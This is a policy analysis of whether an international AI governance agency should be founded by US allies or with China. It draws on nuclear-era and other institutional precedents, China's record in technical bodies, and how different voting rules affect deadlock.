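By then Baruch had already forced a vote. Time's *The Inflexibles* reported that most of the commission opposed his demand for an immediate showdown and that he made his first concession only after months of diplomacy. The commission adopted its report 10-0 on 30 December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to Kihss (1946) in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*. The report included the ban on vetoing punishments, but it still had to go to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it, so winning the vote gained Baruch nothing. The plan was effectively dead by early 1947, according to the Department of Energy's *International Control*. The talks continued until 1949, the year the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

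Better diplomacy might not have helped. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko concluded forty years later that Stalin would never have given up the bomb. The US Congress was also reluctant to share. While the commission was debating Baruch's plan, Congress passed a law that stopped the government from sharing even industrial atomic information until effective safeguards existed.

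Moscow had a seat, a vote and a veto in these talks, so they did not fail because it was excluded. Stalin wanted the bomb more than he wanted any agreement that would have denied it to him. If China or the United States came to want superintelligence more than an agreement that would deny it to them, a founding seat would not change that.

### Trying to corner the uranium

In October 1946, an American delegate to the UN talks suggested as a fallback that the United States and its allies acquire so much of the world's uranium that other countries would have to "pay the price of admission" by giving up nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and Canada ran a joint purchasing agency along these lines, which for several years bought nearly all the uranium mined outside the Soviet bloc.

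Some American officials, including General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime project, expected their monopoly on the bomb to last as long as 20 years, but it lasted only four. The Soviet Union did not need the West's uranium because it mined its own at home and in Eastern Europe. The Western suppliers also eventually split over safeguards. Canada's talks to sell uranium to France broke down because Canada insisted on safeguards, and in 1963 South Africa agreed to sell to France without them, at a third of the price Canada had quoted.

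This is the closest precedent for using chips to bring China into an agency, and it is discouraging. Chips should give the allies more leverage, because a country cannot mine them and only a few companies make the machines that produce them. But the allies could again overestimate how long their lead will last. They would also need every important supplier to keep cooperating, even if a rival customer offered one of them a good contract.

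### How the allies began the IAEA without Moscow

In December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers contribute uranium and fissile material (the kind that can sustain a chain reaction) to an international agency. The agency would distribute the material for peaceful uses, leaving less for bombs. Eisenhower said the Soviet Union would have to contribute.

The Soviet Union first demanded a promise never to use nuclear weapons. Its foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, also objected that spreading reactors would spread material for bombs. Gerard Smith, who advised the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, had to explain to him that Molotov was better informed on the technical question.

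On 1 May 1954, the United States told Moscow that it would go ahead with the agency with or without the Soviet Union. The State Department's *History of IAEA Negotiations* (1956) describes how American officials then assembled a drafting group. They started with Britain and Canada, added France, and brought in Belgium, South Africa, Australia and Portugal because those four produced uranium. Some officials worried that the group included nobody from Latin America and hardly anyone from Asia or Africa. They considered adding Brazil and India, but thought eight countries were already a lot for drafting. The eight planned to finish the statute, start the agency and then invite everyone else to join.

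The Soviet Union's absence made the plans for the agency less ambitious. The United States saw little point in giving its fissile material to a common pool if the Soviet Union kept all of its own. In November 1954, the American ambassador to the UN suggested that the agency could act as a clearing house, passing requests to countries willing to supply the material. This would have removed the disarmament part of Eisenhower's idea.

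The Soviet Union then changed its position in stages. In late November 1954, it agreed that talks on peaceful uses did not have to wait for a promise on nuclear weapons. In July 1955, eleven days before Washington sent it the draft, it agreed to join the negotiations and offered 50 kilograms of fissile material. In October, it accepted the draft as a basis for negotiation and asked for several changes, including permanent seats on the agency's board for the five permanent members of the Security Council and inspections that respected countries' sovereign rights.

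The Soviet Union would probably have become easier to negotiate with regardless of what Washington did. Stalin had died in March 1953, and his successors were joining international organisations of many kinds. The Soviet Union entered the International Labour Organization and UNESCO in 1954, though neither had threatened to leave it behind. Supporters of an allies-first coalition could argue that Moscow changed its position because the Americans had started without it, and that may have helped.

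Other governments also put pressure on the eight at the UN General Assembly in autumn 1955, where several complained that they'd had too little say in the statute. The United States invited Brazil, Czechoslovakia, India and the Soviet Union to join the drafting group. According to the State Department history, Washington also acted when it did because Moscow had proposed a meeting of its own and Washington wanted to send out the invitations first.

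### What changed when Moscow joined the drafting

The twelve countries met in Washington from February to April 1956. The Americans brought a thorough revision of the earlier draft, which served as the basis for most of the talks. James Wadsworth, their chief negotiator, told Dulles confidentially in *Report of the Chairman, United States Delegation to the Working Level Meeting* (1956) that the original Soviet amendments would have produced an agency that did very little. They would have capped its budget, limited it to handling token amounts of nuclear material and subordinated it to the Security Council and the General Assembly.

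The Soviet delegation dropped some of these demands, recorded reservations on six points and voted for the text as a whole. Its leader, Georgy Zarubin, had suggested that vote so that the twelve could announce a unanimous result. Moscow did get a requirement that the agency report to the Security Council when its work raised questions of international security, which kept the Soviet veto relevant.

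Bechhoefer and Stein (1957), in *Atoms for Peace*, an account by two advisers to the American negotiators, trace how the text developed through three versions. These were the main changes:

| | Eight-nation draft, August 1955 | Twelve-nation draft, April 1956 | Final statute, October 1956 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board of Governors | 16 seats, six of them elected by the members | 23 seats, ten of them elected | No change |
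| Inspection | General provisions | Detailed rules on records, reports and access for inspectors in countries that receive help, with agency control over how they use the plutonium they produce | The same, except that countries may keep the plutonium they need for research or for reactors they have or are building |
| Conference of all members | Elects part of the board and approves the budget | Can also propose subjects to the board and ask it for reports | Can also debate anything within the statute, decide questions the board refers to it and approve the choice of director general |

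The atomic powers lost some of their influence over the board as more countries joined the talks. Wadsworth regretted this, but still expected at least 13 of the 23 governors to side with the United States on important questions.

The inspection rules became more detailed while the Soviet Union was taking part in the negotiations. It did little to bring this about, since American officials had decided they needed clearer rules before they could supply material, but its presence didn't prevent the improvement. India resisted most, with some help from France, a friendly country and one of the original eight.

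Both superpowers could easily accept these inspection rules because the rules did not apply to them. Inspectors would go to countries that received help from the agency or asked for inspection, and the United States and the Soviet Union expected to give help. Soviet diplomats did complain that inspection infringed the sovereignty of poorer countries. Wadsworth noted that the only specific commitment a country made by joining was to pay a small share of the administrative budget.

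### The 1956 conference and what followed

Delegates from 82 countries met in New York on 20 September 1956 to settle the final text. The twelve sponsors had protected their draft with a rule that any amendment needed a two-thirds majority, or about 55 votes. Smith (1956), in *Observations on the IAEA Conference*, judged that this rule had "paid off excellently". The conference voted on some sixty amendments and adopted about half, but none that the United States opposed.

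Bechhoefer and Stein report that arguments over inspection took up about half of the debates. India objected that the agency would have a lasting hold over the economies of countries that accepted its help. A compromise on plutonium removed the last obstacle. The conference approved the statute unanimously, and 70 countries signed it on 26 October, 15 months after Moscow had agreed to negotiate.

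Smith complained that the Soviets had enjoyed a "free ride", because they had become one of the agency's dominant powers without having to contribute anything. He also doubted that its inspections would matter much, since most countries preferred to get their reactors directly from a supplier. He was right about inspections for several years. The United States had signed nuclear cooperation agreements with 42 countries by the end of 1959. The Soviet Union had signed 26 by 1968, and it did not require its customers to accept inspection. Fischer recalls in *Looking back* that Eisenhower had four main tasks in mind for the agency, and that when it opened in 1957 there was no prospect of it taking on any of them soon.

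The agency became important after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when Washington and Moscow began to look for common ground on nuclear arms. Both wanted to keep the bomb from other countries. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required countries without nuclear weapons to accept the agency's inspections on all their nuclear material. The agency already had a working inspectorate, so the two powers did not have to negotiate one. If the Soviet Union had stayed outside, it could have undermined the system by continuing to sell reactors without inspection. Even with both powers inside, the agency did not discover Iraq's secret weapons programme until 1991.

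The IAEA is the best historical support for starting with allies. The United States and seven friendly governments wrote a draft, let the Soviet Union into the talks before anyone signed, and got an agreement that kept most of what they wanted. But an AI agency that capped training runs or inspected data centres in the United States and China would require far more of China than the IAEA's statute required of the Soviet Union, and in that respect would be closer to the Baruch Plan. The IAEA's history is a better guide for an agency that mainly tested models or stopped dangerous ones from spreading to third countries, because the United States and China could agree to that without giving up their own programmes.

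### Five shorter cases

The Soviet Union had a mixed record in other bodies:

| Body | Was Moscow invited? | Did it join? | What did that do to the rules? | Did the body work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO, for civil aviation | Yes, in 1944, but it pulled out just before the conference | In 1970 | Other countries wrote the charter and 26 years of standards | Yes, although flights to the Soviet Union depended on separate agreements |
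| International Monetary Fund and World Bank | Yes, it attended the Bretton Woods conference in 1944 | No, it never ratified (Russia joined in 1992) | Negotiators made concessions to Moscow that stayed in the text | Yes, for their members |
| World Health Organization | Yes, it signed the constitution in 1946 | Yes, but it walked out in 1949 and came back in the mid-1950s | Little visible effect | Yes, and it achieved more after Moscow returned |
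| Intelsat, for satellite communications | Moscow was not among the founding negotiators | No, it helped set up a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971 | The United States began with a majority of the votes | Yes, it covered the globe by 1969 |
| Nuclear suppliers' group | Yes, it was one of seven original participants in 1975 | Yes | Members agreed common conditions for nuclear exports | Partly, since some buyers found ways around them |

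The Soviet Union stayed away from the conference that founded the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) because Spain, Portugal and Switzerland were attending, and it considered their governments hostile. Its absence was inconvenient, but American and French airlines could still fly safely to each other's airports. The Soviet Union eventually joined, but in 1983 one of its fighters still shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing 269 people. ICAO's members responded by adding an explicit ban on using weapons against civil aircraft in flight to the organization's founding treaty.

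At Bretton Woods, the Soviet delegates obtained the third-largest quota in the International Monetary Fund. They also got a clause that let a member change its exchange rate without the Fund's approval if the change didn't affect other members' transactions. The clause suited a government that controlled all its foreign trade. But Moscow let the ratification deadline pass at the end of 1945. Drafters of an AI charter could make any special terms for China lapse if it did not ratify.

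An agency that keeps a departing member's seat open may benefit later, as the World Health Organization did when the Soviet Union and its allies left. Its constitution had no procedure for leaving, so the organisation treated them as inactive members, which made it easy for them to return. In 1958, a Soviet deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, proposed a worldwide campaign to eradicate smallpox. The Soviet Union gave large amounts of vaccine, and the organisation declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

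Intelsat gave its founders a lot of power, but only temporarily. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the United States began with 60.1% of the votes in 1964. Later entrants could hold no more than 17% between them, so the American share could not fall below 50.5%. In return, the United States had to promise to renegotiate. The permanent terms that took effect in 1973 capped its share at 40% and began to transfer management of the system away from an American company. A similar deadline in an AI charter would give China a definite date to bargain over the rules, whether or not it had joined by then.

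The suppliers' group began after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had provided for peaceful purposes. Several governments wanted to sell only to countries that accepted inspection of all their nuclear plants. The Soviet Union supported this rule because it did not want more countries to get the bomb. France and West Germany, American allies that were competing for reactor sales, resisted it, so the group required inspection only of what its members exported until it adopted the stricter rule in 1992.

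### What the cases suggest

The Soviet Union's absence from an agency did the least harm where the country could not endanger members from outside. Intelsat's members could still telephone each other, and the International Monetary Fund's members could still lend to each other. Much of the harm fell on the Soviet Union itself. Health was an intermediate case, because a disease that survives in one country can spread to the rest. Controls on nuclear weapons could not have worked at all without the Soviet Union, and controls on nuclear exports would have been much weaker.

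For an AI agency, common testing standards and scientific assessment are closer to aviation, while a cap on frontier training is closer to the control of nuclear weapons.

This pattern rests on only seven cases, and people remember them partly because of how they turned out. Proposals that never got as far as a conference leave much less of a record. The cases also differ in more than membership. Intelsat would have been an easier project than the Baruch Plan even if Moscow had treated both the same way, because satellite communications made money and the Baruch Plan asked governments to surrender their most powerful weapon. Stalin's death also affected several of the later cases, which makes it hard to tell whether an invitation, a charter or a new leadership changed Soviet policy.

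The cases are probably most useful for ruling out two simple claims, that a rival's presence always weakens the rules and that its absence always makes a body futile. The suppliers' group and the IAEA's inspection provisions are counterexamples to the first. Some bodies did succeed without the Soviet Union, but none of them was trying to restrain its most important military technology.

### How China differs from the Soviet Union

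The Soviet Union traded relatively little with the West, so an organisation could shut it out, or do without it, at little cost to the members. China is the world's largest exporter of goods. It would have much more to lose from a trade threat than the Soviet Union did, but so would the countries making the threat. China also refines most of the world's rare earths, which chipmakers and many other manufacturers need, and it restricted their export in 2025 during its trade dispute with the United States.

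Intersputnik stayed small because the Soviet Union had little to offer that Intelsat's members wanted. Chinese AI models are only months behind American ones in most comparisons, and people around the world already use them, so a Chinese-led agency that came with access to these models would be much more attractive than Intersputnik was. But China still wants foreign chips, whereas the Soviet Union had its own uranium. That gives the allies a kind of leverage over Beijing that they lacked over Stalin, as long as China's own chips remain inferior.

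China's diplomatic position is also much stronger than the Soviet Union's was. Only Poland abstained with the Soviet Union in 1946. In 1956, a Soviet proposal to give communist China a seat on the IAEA's board lost by nine votes to three. China now belongs to every major body in these cases that is still an intergovernmental organisation, and 38 countries have signed the agreement founding WAICO.

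An allied draft for an AI agency would therefore have less support at its conference than the atomic agency's draft had in 1956. The two-thirds rule would still make the draft hard to amend, but countries that disliked it could decline to sign and join WAICO instead. In 1956 there was no rival atomic agency to join. The same rule would make a Chinese draft just as hard to amend if China called the conference first.

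## How China has acted inside international technical bodies

China has belonged to most of the world's technical organisations for decades, so its record offers a test of the fear of deadlock and dilution. It has held up decisions for years in some of these bodies, but in others it has accepted expensive rules and largely kept to them. The United States has obstructed several of the same bodies, and comparing the two countries helps separate behaviour peculiar to China from what any great power might do.

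### Proposing standards

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, sets technical standards for telephone and data networks. In September 2019, Huawei, two state-owned telephone companies and China's industry ministry asked it to lead work on "New IP", a successor to the Internet Protocol, which computers use to address and route data. According to ETNO (2024), an association of European telecoms operators, they wanted the ITU to take responsibility for a "top-down design" of the future network.

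The proposal was contentious mainly because of who would control the protocols. The Internet Engineering Task Force, an open group of engineers, maintains the current ones, whereas governments hold the votes at the ITU. Critics feared that the change would make censorship easier. The Internet Society (2020), a nonprofit that supports the Task Force, objected on technical grounds that a new protocol system would probably produce several networks that could not work together. The Internet Governance Project, in *About that Chinese reinvention of the Internet* (2020), considered the alarm exaggerated because Huawei had presented a vision of holographic calls and asked for a research group, but had not offered a specification that anyone could adopt.

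Badran (2022) records in *Internet Evolution Approaches* that China's proposal was renamed "Future Vertical Communications Networks" in July 2020. European operators still opposed it, and the ITU's standards assembly met in March 2022 without adopting it. This case is poor evidence for deadlock, because the ITU carried on with its work after other members refused the proposal.

*Geopolitics of digital standards* (2021) discusses New IP alongside a proposed ITU standard for facial recognition in video surveillance. The Financial Times reported in December 2019 that the Chinese companies ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom had made several such proposals, and that the intended uses included police tracking of people in public places. The ITU had already approved a related standard in June 2019 for street lights that can carry cameras. ITU standards are voluntary, but many governments in Africa, the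 Middle East and Asia adopt them as policy.

The danger here is that Chinese companies submit drafts on subjects where few others compete, and those drafts become the standard. Nikkei counted 830 Chinese documents on wired communications at the ITU in 2019, more than South Korea, the United States and Japan submitted together. Such counts measure effort better than influence, since many documents are minor and American companies take much of their work to industry bodies instead. But some Chinese proposals succeed. In 2024 the ITU adopted three for 6G, the next generation of mobile networks, according to The Star's *China sets some global standards for 6G tech* (2024). If China joined an AI agency, other members would need to send enough experts to write competing drafts.

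### Blocking Antarctic reserves

The clearest case of deadlock occurred in the commission that manages fishing around Antarctica, where all 27 members must agree. The United States and New Zealand proposed a marine reserve in the Ross Sea in 2012, and China and Russia objected. The sponsors cut the reserve's size and added a zone for krill research. China dropped its objection at the 2015 meeting, and Russia followed in October 2016.

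The reserve covers 1.55 million square kilometres, down from the 2.3 million its sponsors sought in 2013, and it expires after 35 years unless every member agrees to renew it. Needing China's consent delayed the reserve by four years and weakened its terms. The result was still the largest marine reserve in the world at the time, and it binds the countries that fish there, including China.

The commission has created no new reserve since. Heilprin (2026) reports in *Antarctic protection talks fail for 10th year amid krill fishing dispute* that its latest meeting, in Hobart, Australia, ended on October 30, 2026 without a new reserve or revised rules for krill fishing. The krill rules became weaker in 2024, when members failed to renew a measure that spread the catch over a wide area. The next season, the fleet reached its overall catch limit for the first time.

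China may now be trying to redefine reserves as well as block them. *China's Antarctic marine protected area has a Soviet name* (Walters, 2026) describes a document attributed to Beijing that proposes a reserve in the Cosmonauts Sea, under a model of protection that China also wants to write into the commission's general rules. If other members accepted that model to get the reserve, they would end the deadlock but weaken the protection that reserves provide.

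Russia also opposed the reserves, and China often blocks proposals together with Russia. China cast all its UN Security Council vetoes between 2000 and 2024 with Russia. By 2024 it had cast about 20 vetoes in total, while the United States had cast more than 80. Veto counts understate a country's power to obstruct, because diplomats soften or drop texts they expect it to veto, but this applies to the United States as well.

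### Who diluted the autonomous weapons text

In the UN talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, China has been less obstructive than the United States. In a 2024 statement, it said it supports a binding treaty, but only "when conditions are ripe". The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* explains that this means once countries have agreed on definitions and scope, which could let Beijing postpone a treaty for as long as it likes.

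China's definition of "unacceptable" autonomous weapons would make the treaty very narrow. A working paper by China (2022) separates these from "acceptable" ones. An unacceptable weapon must be lethal, work with no human intervention, be impossible to stop once launched, kill indiscriminately and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Few armies would want such a weapon. *China's position on autonomous weapons*, a forum post that draws on interviews with Chinese delegates, reports that the delegates don't consider the definition narrow, because they think technologically advanced countries could soon build weapons with no human oversight.

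Countries had a chance to start negotiating a treaty on AI weapons in November 2026, at a conference of the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Three weeks earlier, a UN committee had voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, in favor of negotiating an instrument. The five opponents were the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

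The conference needed consensus, and its text became weaker over two days. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), written from the position of a treaty supporter, follows the changes:

1. By Thursday evening, the draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate".
2. On Friday afternoon, a new draft called for a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone present understood.
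3. Around two on Saturday morning, the protocol had become an "instrument", so it might not be binding.
4. By half past three, delegates had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and removed a reference to prohibitions and restrictions.

According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), experts will now work on the instrument until 2028, and governments will then decide whether to make it legally binding.

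The UN talks on an autonomous weapons treaty in Geneva collapsed after objections from Russia, not China. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, lists China among the countries that expressed support or willingness for a new protocol. It also reports that Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea resisted being bound by a new law. A conference of the United States and its allies, without China or Russia, might therefore have weakened the text too.

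This isn't strong evidence that China would accept a binding rule. Beijing could support a protocol without expecting to be bound by it if it thought Moscow and Washington would block it. Its support would be stronger evidence if it continued when China's was the last vote needed.

### Keeping Taiwan out

China has been least flexible about Taiwan. Taiwan attended the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting that governs the World Health Organization (WHO), as an observer from 2009 to 2016, and ICAO's 2013 assembly as a guest. These invitations came while Taiwan had a president who favoured closer ties with Beijing. Tsai Ing-wen, who did not accept that Taiwan was part of one China, took office in May 2016. ICAO did not invite Taiwan to its assembly that autumn, and the WHO stopped inviting it in 2017.

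Beijing says the 1971 UN resolution that gave it China's seat settles the question of Taiwan's participation. The United States and others reply that the resolution does not mention Taiwan. In practice, Taiwan's aviation authority, which manages busy airspace, gets much of its information about international safety standards indirectly.

China's position on Taiwan has also hurt it diplomatically elsewhere. Its only two solo vetoes of the 1990s were against UN missions in Guatemala and Macedonia, which had little to do with Chinese security but were in countries that recognised Taiwan.

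An AI agency would need Taiwan more than the WHO does, because an agency that tracked chips could not monitor them at the factory without Taiwanese participation. Taiwan could take part without being recognized as a state. It belongs to the World Trade Organization (WTO) as a "separate customs territory" and to the Asia-Pacific economic forum, APEC, as "Chinese Taipei". China entered APEC together with Taiwan in 1991 and joined the WTO three weeks before Taiwan did. In both cases, negotiators had agreed on Taiwan's status before China had a member's power to object.

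That favours settling Taiwan's position in the charter. If the allies founded the agency and admitted Taiwan under a similar name, China would have to accept Taiwan's presence to join, as it did at the WTO, and might stay out instead. If China were a founder, it would have to agree to the name at the start. Leaving the question for later would be the worst choice, since Taiwan would depend on an annual invitation that Beijing could block.

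### Following rules at a cost

The best evidence against the fear comes from the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. China stayed out at first because it thought poor countries should not have to pay for a problem that rich countries had caused. It joined in 1991, after members agreed on a fund to cover developing countries' costs. Members also gave those countries ten extra years to phase out the chemicals. China banned most production of CFCs, the main chemicals concerned, in 2007, ahead of the 2010 deadline.

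Some Chinese factories then cheated. In 2018, Montzka and colleagues reported in Nature that global emissions of CFC-11, which manufacturers had used to make insulating foam, were about 13,000 tonnes a year higher than before 2013, although countries had reported almost no production. In 2019, Rigby and colleagues used air samples from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the rise to eastern China. They found that emissions there were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, at least 40% to 60% of the global increase.

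Chinese authorities inspected factories and prosecuted some producers. Park and colleagues reported in 2021 that emissions from eastern China had fallen by 2019 to about 5,000 tonnes a year, roughly their level before the rise. The government either had not known about the production or had not stopped it until foreign scientists found it. It did act after that, and the same stations could check whether the action had worked, but air sampling in another country cannot detect an AI training run.

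China's record at the WTO is also better than its reputation. In 2018, James Bacchus, Simon Lester and Huan Zhu of the Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours free trade, examined 22 completed disputes against China. They found that China had taken some step towards opening its market in all but one, which the complainant had not pursued. After losing a case over rare earths in 2014, for example, China removed its export quotas and duties on them within a year.

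"Some step" is a low standard, though. The legal scholar Timothy Webster has called China's approach "paper compliance", because China often changes the measure that the judges condemned but keeps the policy behind it. In 2012, a WTO panel ruled against China's restrictions on foreign payment card companies. American Express did not get a licence to process payments in China's currency until 2020, and Mastercard's joint venture got one in 2023. By then, Chinese payment apps had taken most of the market. In 2025, China restricted rare earth exports again, this time through licences that it justified on security grounds. An AI agency could face the same problem if China obeyed a ruling years late, when the model in question was obsolete.

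The United States has done more damage than China to the WTO's system for settling disputes. Since 2017 it has refused to approve new judges for the Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019. A country that loses a case can now avoid a final ruling by appealing, because the Appellate Body has no judges. In 2020 China joined the European Union and others in a substitute appeals system, but the United States did not. The United States has also never complied with a 2005 ruling in favour of Antigua over online gambling.

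### Letting inspectors in

China joined the IAEA in 1984 and later offered some of its civilian nuclear plants for inspection. In 2002 it became the first of the five recognised nuclear powers to bring into force an Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the agency more information and access. The United States followed in 2009. These arrangements are voluntary for nuclear powers and cover only what each country chooses, so China gave up little by accepting them.

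China has also withdrawn some of this openness. It stopped its voluntary reports on civilian plutonium in 2017, the year it began building a reactor that could produce more plutonium. A country can stop reporting voluntarily just when its reports would be most useful, and it could do the same with voluntary reports on AI training.

The inquiry into the origins of COVID-19 went much worse. China supported the May 2020 World Health Assembly resolution that called for it. An international team spent four weeks in Wuhan in early 2021, and the WHO's head, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said afterwards that its members had struggled to get raw data. The United States and 13 other governments complained about delays and lack of access. That July, China rejected the WHO's plan for a second phase, which included audits of Wuhan laboratories. The WHO's scientific advisers reported in June 2025 that China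 had still not supplied genetic sequences from many early patients or details of the laboratories' work and safety conditions.

The international inquiry into the origins of COVID-19 is the closest precedent for investigating an AI accident in China. The evidence was on Chinese territory, the findings could have embarrassed the Communist Party, and the investigators could not compel anyone to cooperate. China also punished Australia for calling for an independent investigation in April 2020. Within a month, it had imposed tariffs of about 80% on Australian barley, officially for other reasons.

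The United States also limits inspections. Its law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country and lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. An AI agency should therefore expect both countries to demand exceptions for military sites. The Wuhan case stands out because China refused access to civilian records after a disaster that had killed millions of people abroad.

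### What China has signed on AI

Governments have produced many declarations on AI since 2023, none of them binding. These are the main ones on which the two powers' positions are known:

| Text | Date | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to action on military AI, The Hague | February 2023 | Signed | Signed |
| Bletchley Declaration on AI safety | November 2023 | Signed | Signed |
| UN resolution on safe and trustworthy AI | March 2024 | Co-sponsored | Led |
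| Ministerial statement, AI Seoul Summit | May 2024 | Did not sign | Signed |
| UN resolution on AI capacity building | July 2024 | Led | Supported |
| Blueprint for Action on military AI, Seoul | September 2024 | Did not sign | Signed |
| Statement on inclusive AI, Paris | February 2025 | Signed | Did not sign |
| Declaration on military AI, A Coruña, Spain | February 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign |

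China signed five of the eight and the United States signed six, so China has not simply refused to sign. The two countries supported each other's UN resolutions in 2024, but those resolutions excluded military uses and required little of anyone. Since then the United States has become less willing to sign. Only 35 of the 85 countries at the Spanish summit endorsed the summit's declaration.

Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* summarises a Chinese commentator, Jin, who thinks the two countries declined for similar reasons. According to Jin, military AI is so secret that neither could check whether the other was complying, and the declaration's principles were too general to deal with particular dangers such as battlefield misjudgement. These reasons could equally support a stricter agreement with inspections, though neither government has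 asked for one.

China declined to sign the Seoul blueprint, which said that humans must keep control of decisions about using nuclear weapons, as Fortune reported in *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). Two months later, Xi and Biden agreed on almost the same principle. China may have objected to something else in the blueprint, or it may have preferred to make the concession directly to Washington, and get something in return, rather than make it at a conference organised by South Korea, Britain and other American partners. The second explanation would support the case for a US-China core.

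### When China has cooperated

Compensation seems to have made a large difference to China's cooperation. China joined the Montreal Protocol when there was money to pay for phasing out ozone-depleting chemicals, and accepted the Ross Sea reserve after the sponsors had allowed for krill research. It complied with the rare earths ruling partly because it benefited from the trading system that the ruling protected. An AI agency that offered chips or access to models, rather than only restrictions, would provide a comparable benefit.

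Outside evidence also helped. Foreign scientists could measure CFC-11 without entering China, whereas investigators of COVID-19 needed documents that only Chinese officials could release. But evidence was not always enough, since China kept foreign card companies waiting for licences even though everyone could see the delay.

No incentive has worked well where China saw a threat to its claim on Taiwan or to the Party's authority. This is what most clearly sets its record apart. China has protected its military freedom and delayed complying with unwelcome rulings much as the United States has. Leaving China out would therefore make it easier for Taiwan to join and remove one possible veto, but the agency would still face American vetoes.

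The prospects depend on the agency's job. Common tests would place little burden on China and give it the role in rule-making that it wants. In The Washington Times (2024), the China analyst Kendra Schaefer described exclusion from global policy discussions as one of the biggest AI risks facing the country. She cited a local official who hoped that China would eventually help to shape an AI regulator similar to the IAEA. Investigating an accident at a Chinese laboratory would be much harder, especially if officials shared the blame. A cap on training falls between the two. It would impose costs on industry, as the ban on CFCs did, but frontier AI has no substitute that a fund could help China buy. China would therefore probably want the United States to accept the same cap.

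Some of the encouraging cases are weaker evidence because they predate Xi, who took power in 2012. China was poorer and keener to gain acceptance when it joined the Montreal Protocol and the WTO and accepted the Additional Protocol, and most of the obstruction came later. The Ross Sea agreement and the crackdown on CFC-11 happened under Xi, so he has not ruled out cooperation, and founders should give these two cases more weight than the older ones. But China agreed to the first after several years of pressure and acted on the second after several years of cheating, and an agency for frontier AI might not have that long.

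## Whether voting rules can prevent deadlock

China could cause deadlock as a member only if the agency's rules let one country block a decision, and the founders choose those rules. The UN talks on autonomous weapons in November 2026 required consensus, which allowed the United States and Russia to prevent treaty negotiations. A two-thirds rule would probably have let the negotiations go ahead. It would have required support from 86 of the convention's 128 parties, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST.

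### Who can block under each rule

| Rule | What a decision needs | A body that uses it | Who can block alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | No member formally objects | The UN autonomous-weapons talks | Any of the 128 parties |
| Unanimity | Every member says yes | The European Union, for changing its treaties | Any of the 27 members |
| Simple majority | More than half of the votes | The IAEA's Board of Governors, for most decisions | Nobody |
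| Qualified majority | A larger share, often two-thirds | The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), if consensus fails | Nobody |
| Weighted votes | A set share of votes that members hold in different amounts | The International Monetary Fund, where the biggest decisions need 85% | The United States, with about 16.5% |
| Double majority | Majorities of two kinds at once | The Montreal Protocol, for tightening limits on chemicals it already covers | Nobody |
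| Veto | Enough votes, and no objection from certain members | The UN Security Council | China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States |

Under consensus, a government can let a text through by staying silent, even if it would not have voted for it. That makes consensus slightly easier to reach than unanimity, but a determined opponent can block either.

If consensus fails under the Montreal Protocol, the parties can tighten an existing limit by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the rest. The new limit binds every party, even those that voted against it. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. An AI charter could likewise let members lower an existing training limit by vote, but have any new kind of restriction bind only those that ratify it.

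China already belongs to bodies where it cannot block decisions, such as the International Monetary Fund, where it has about 6% of the votes. In June 2025, the IAEA's board voted 19 to three, with 11 abstentions, to find that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations. China and Russia cast two of the three votes against, and China remained a member.

### A small calculation

Suppose an agency has nine members and each supports a typical proposal with probability 0.9, independently of the others. Under unanimity, the chance of passing is 0.9 multiplied by itself nine times, or 39%. If a tenth member joins and agrees only half the time, the chance falls to 19%. A two-thirds rule requires six votes out of nine or seven out of ten, and the chance hardly changes:

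| | Nine members | Ten, with China agreeing half the time | Ten, with China and the United States each agreeing half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 39% | 19% | 11% |
| Two-thirds | 99% | 97% | 93% |

Nine friendly countries would therefore fail to agree on most proposals under unanimity, even without China. Unanimity gets harder to reach as an organisation grows. If each of 128 countries were 99% likely to accept a proposal, they would all accept it only 28% of the time.

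When every member must agree, a very small council is less likely to deadlock. If the United States and China were the only members and each agreed half the time, a quarter of proposals would pass. Adding eight allies who almost always agreed would reduce that to 11%.

### What the calculation leaves out

Governments do not vote independently. Allies often share information and interests, so nine of them would probably agree more than 39% of the time.

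States also bargain, and a proposal that fails under unanimity usually comes back weaker, so the result may be a diluted agreement instead of deadlock. The autonomous-weapons text was weakened this way. As Løvold notes, experts must now draft the resulting "instrument" by consensus, so Russia or the United States can block it again.

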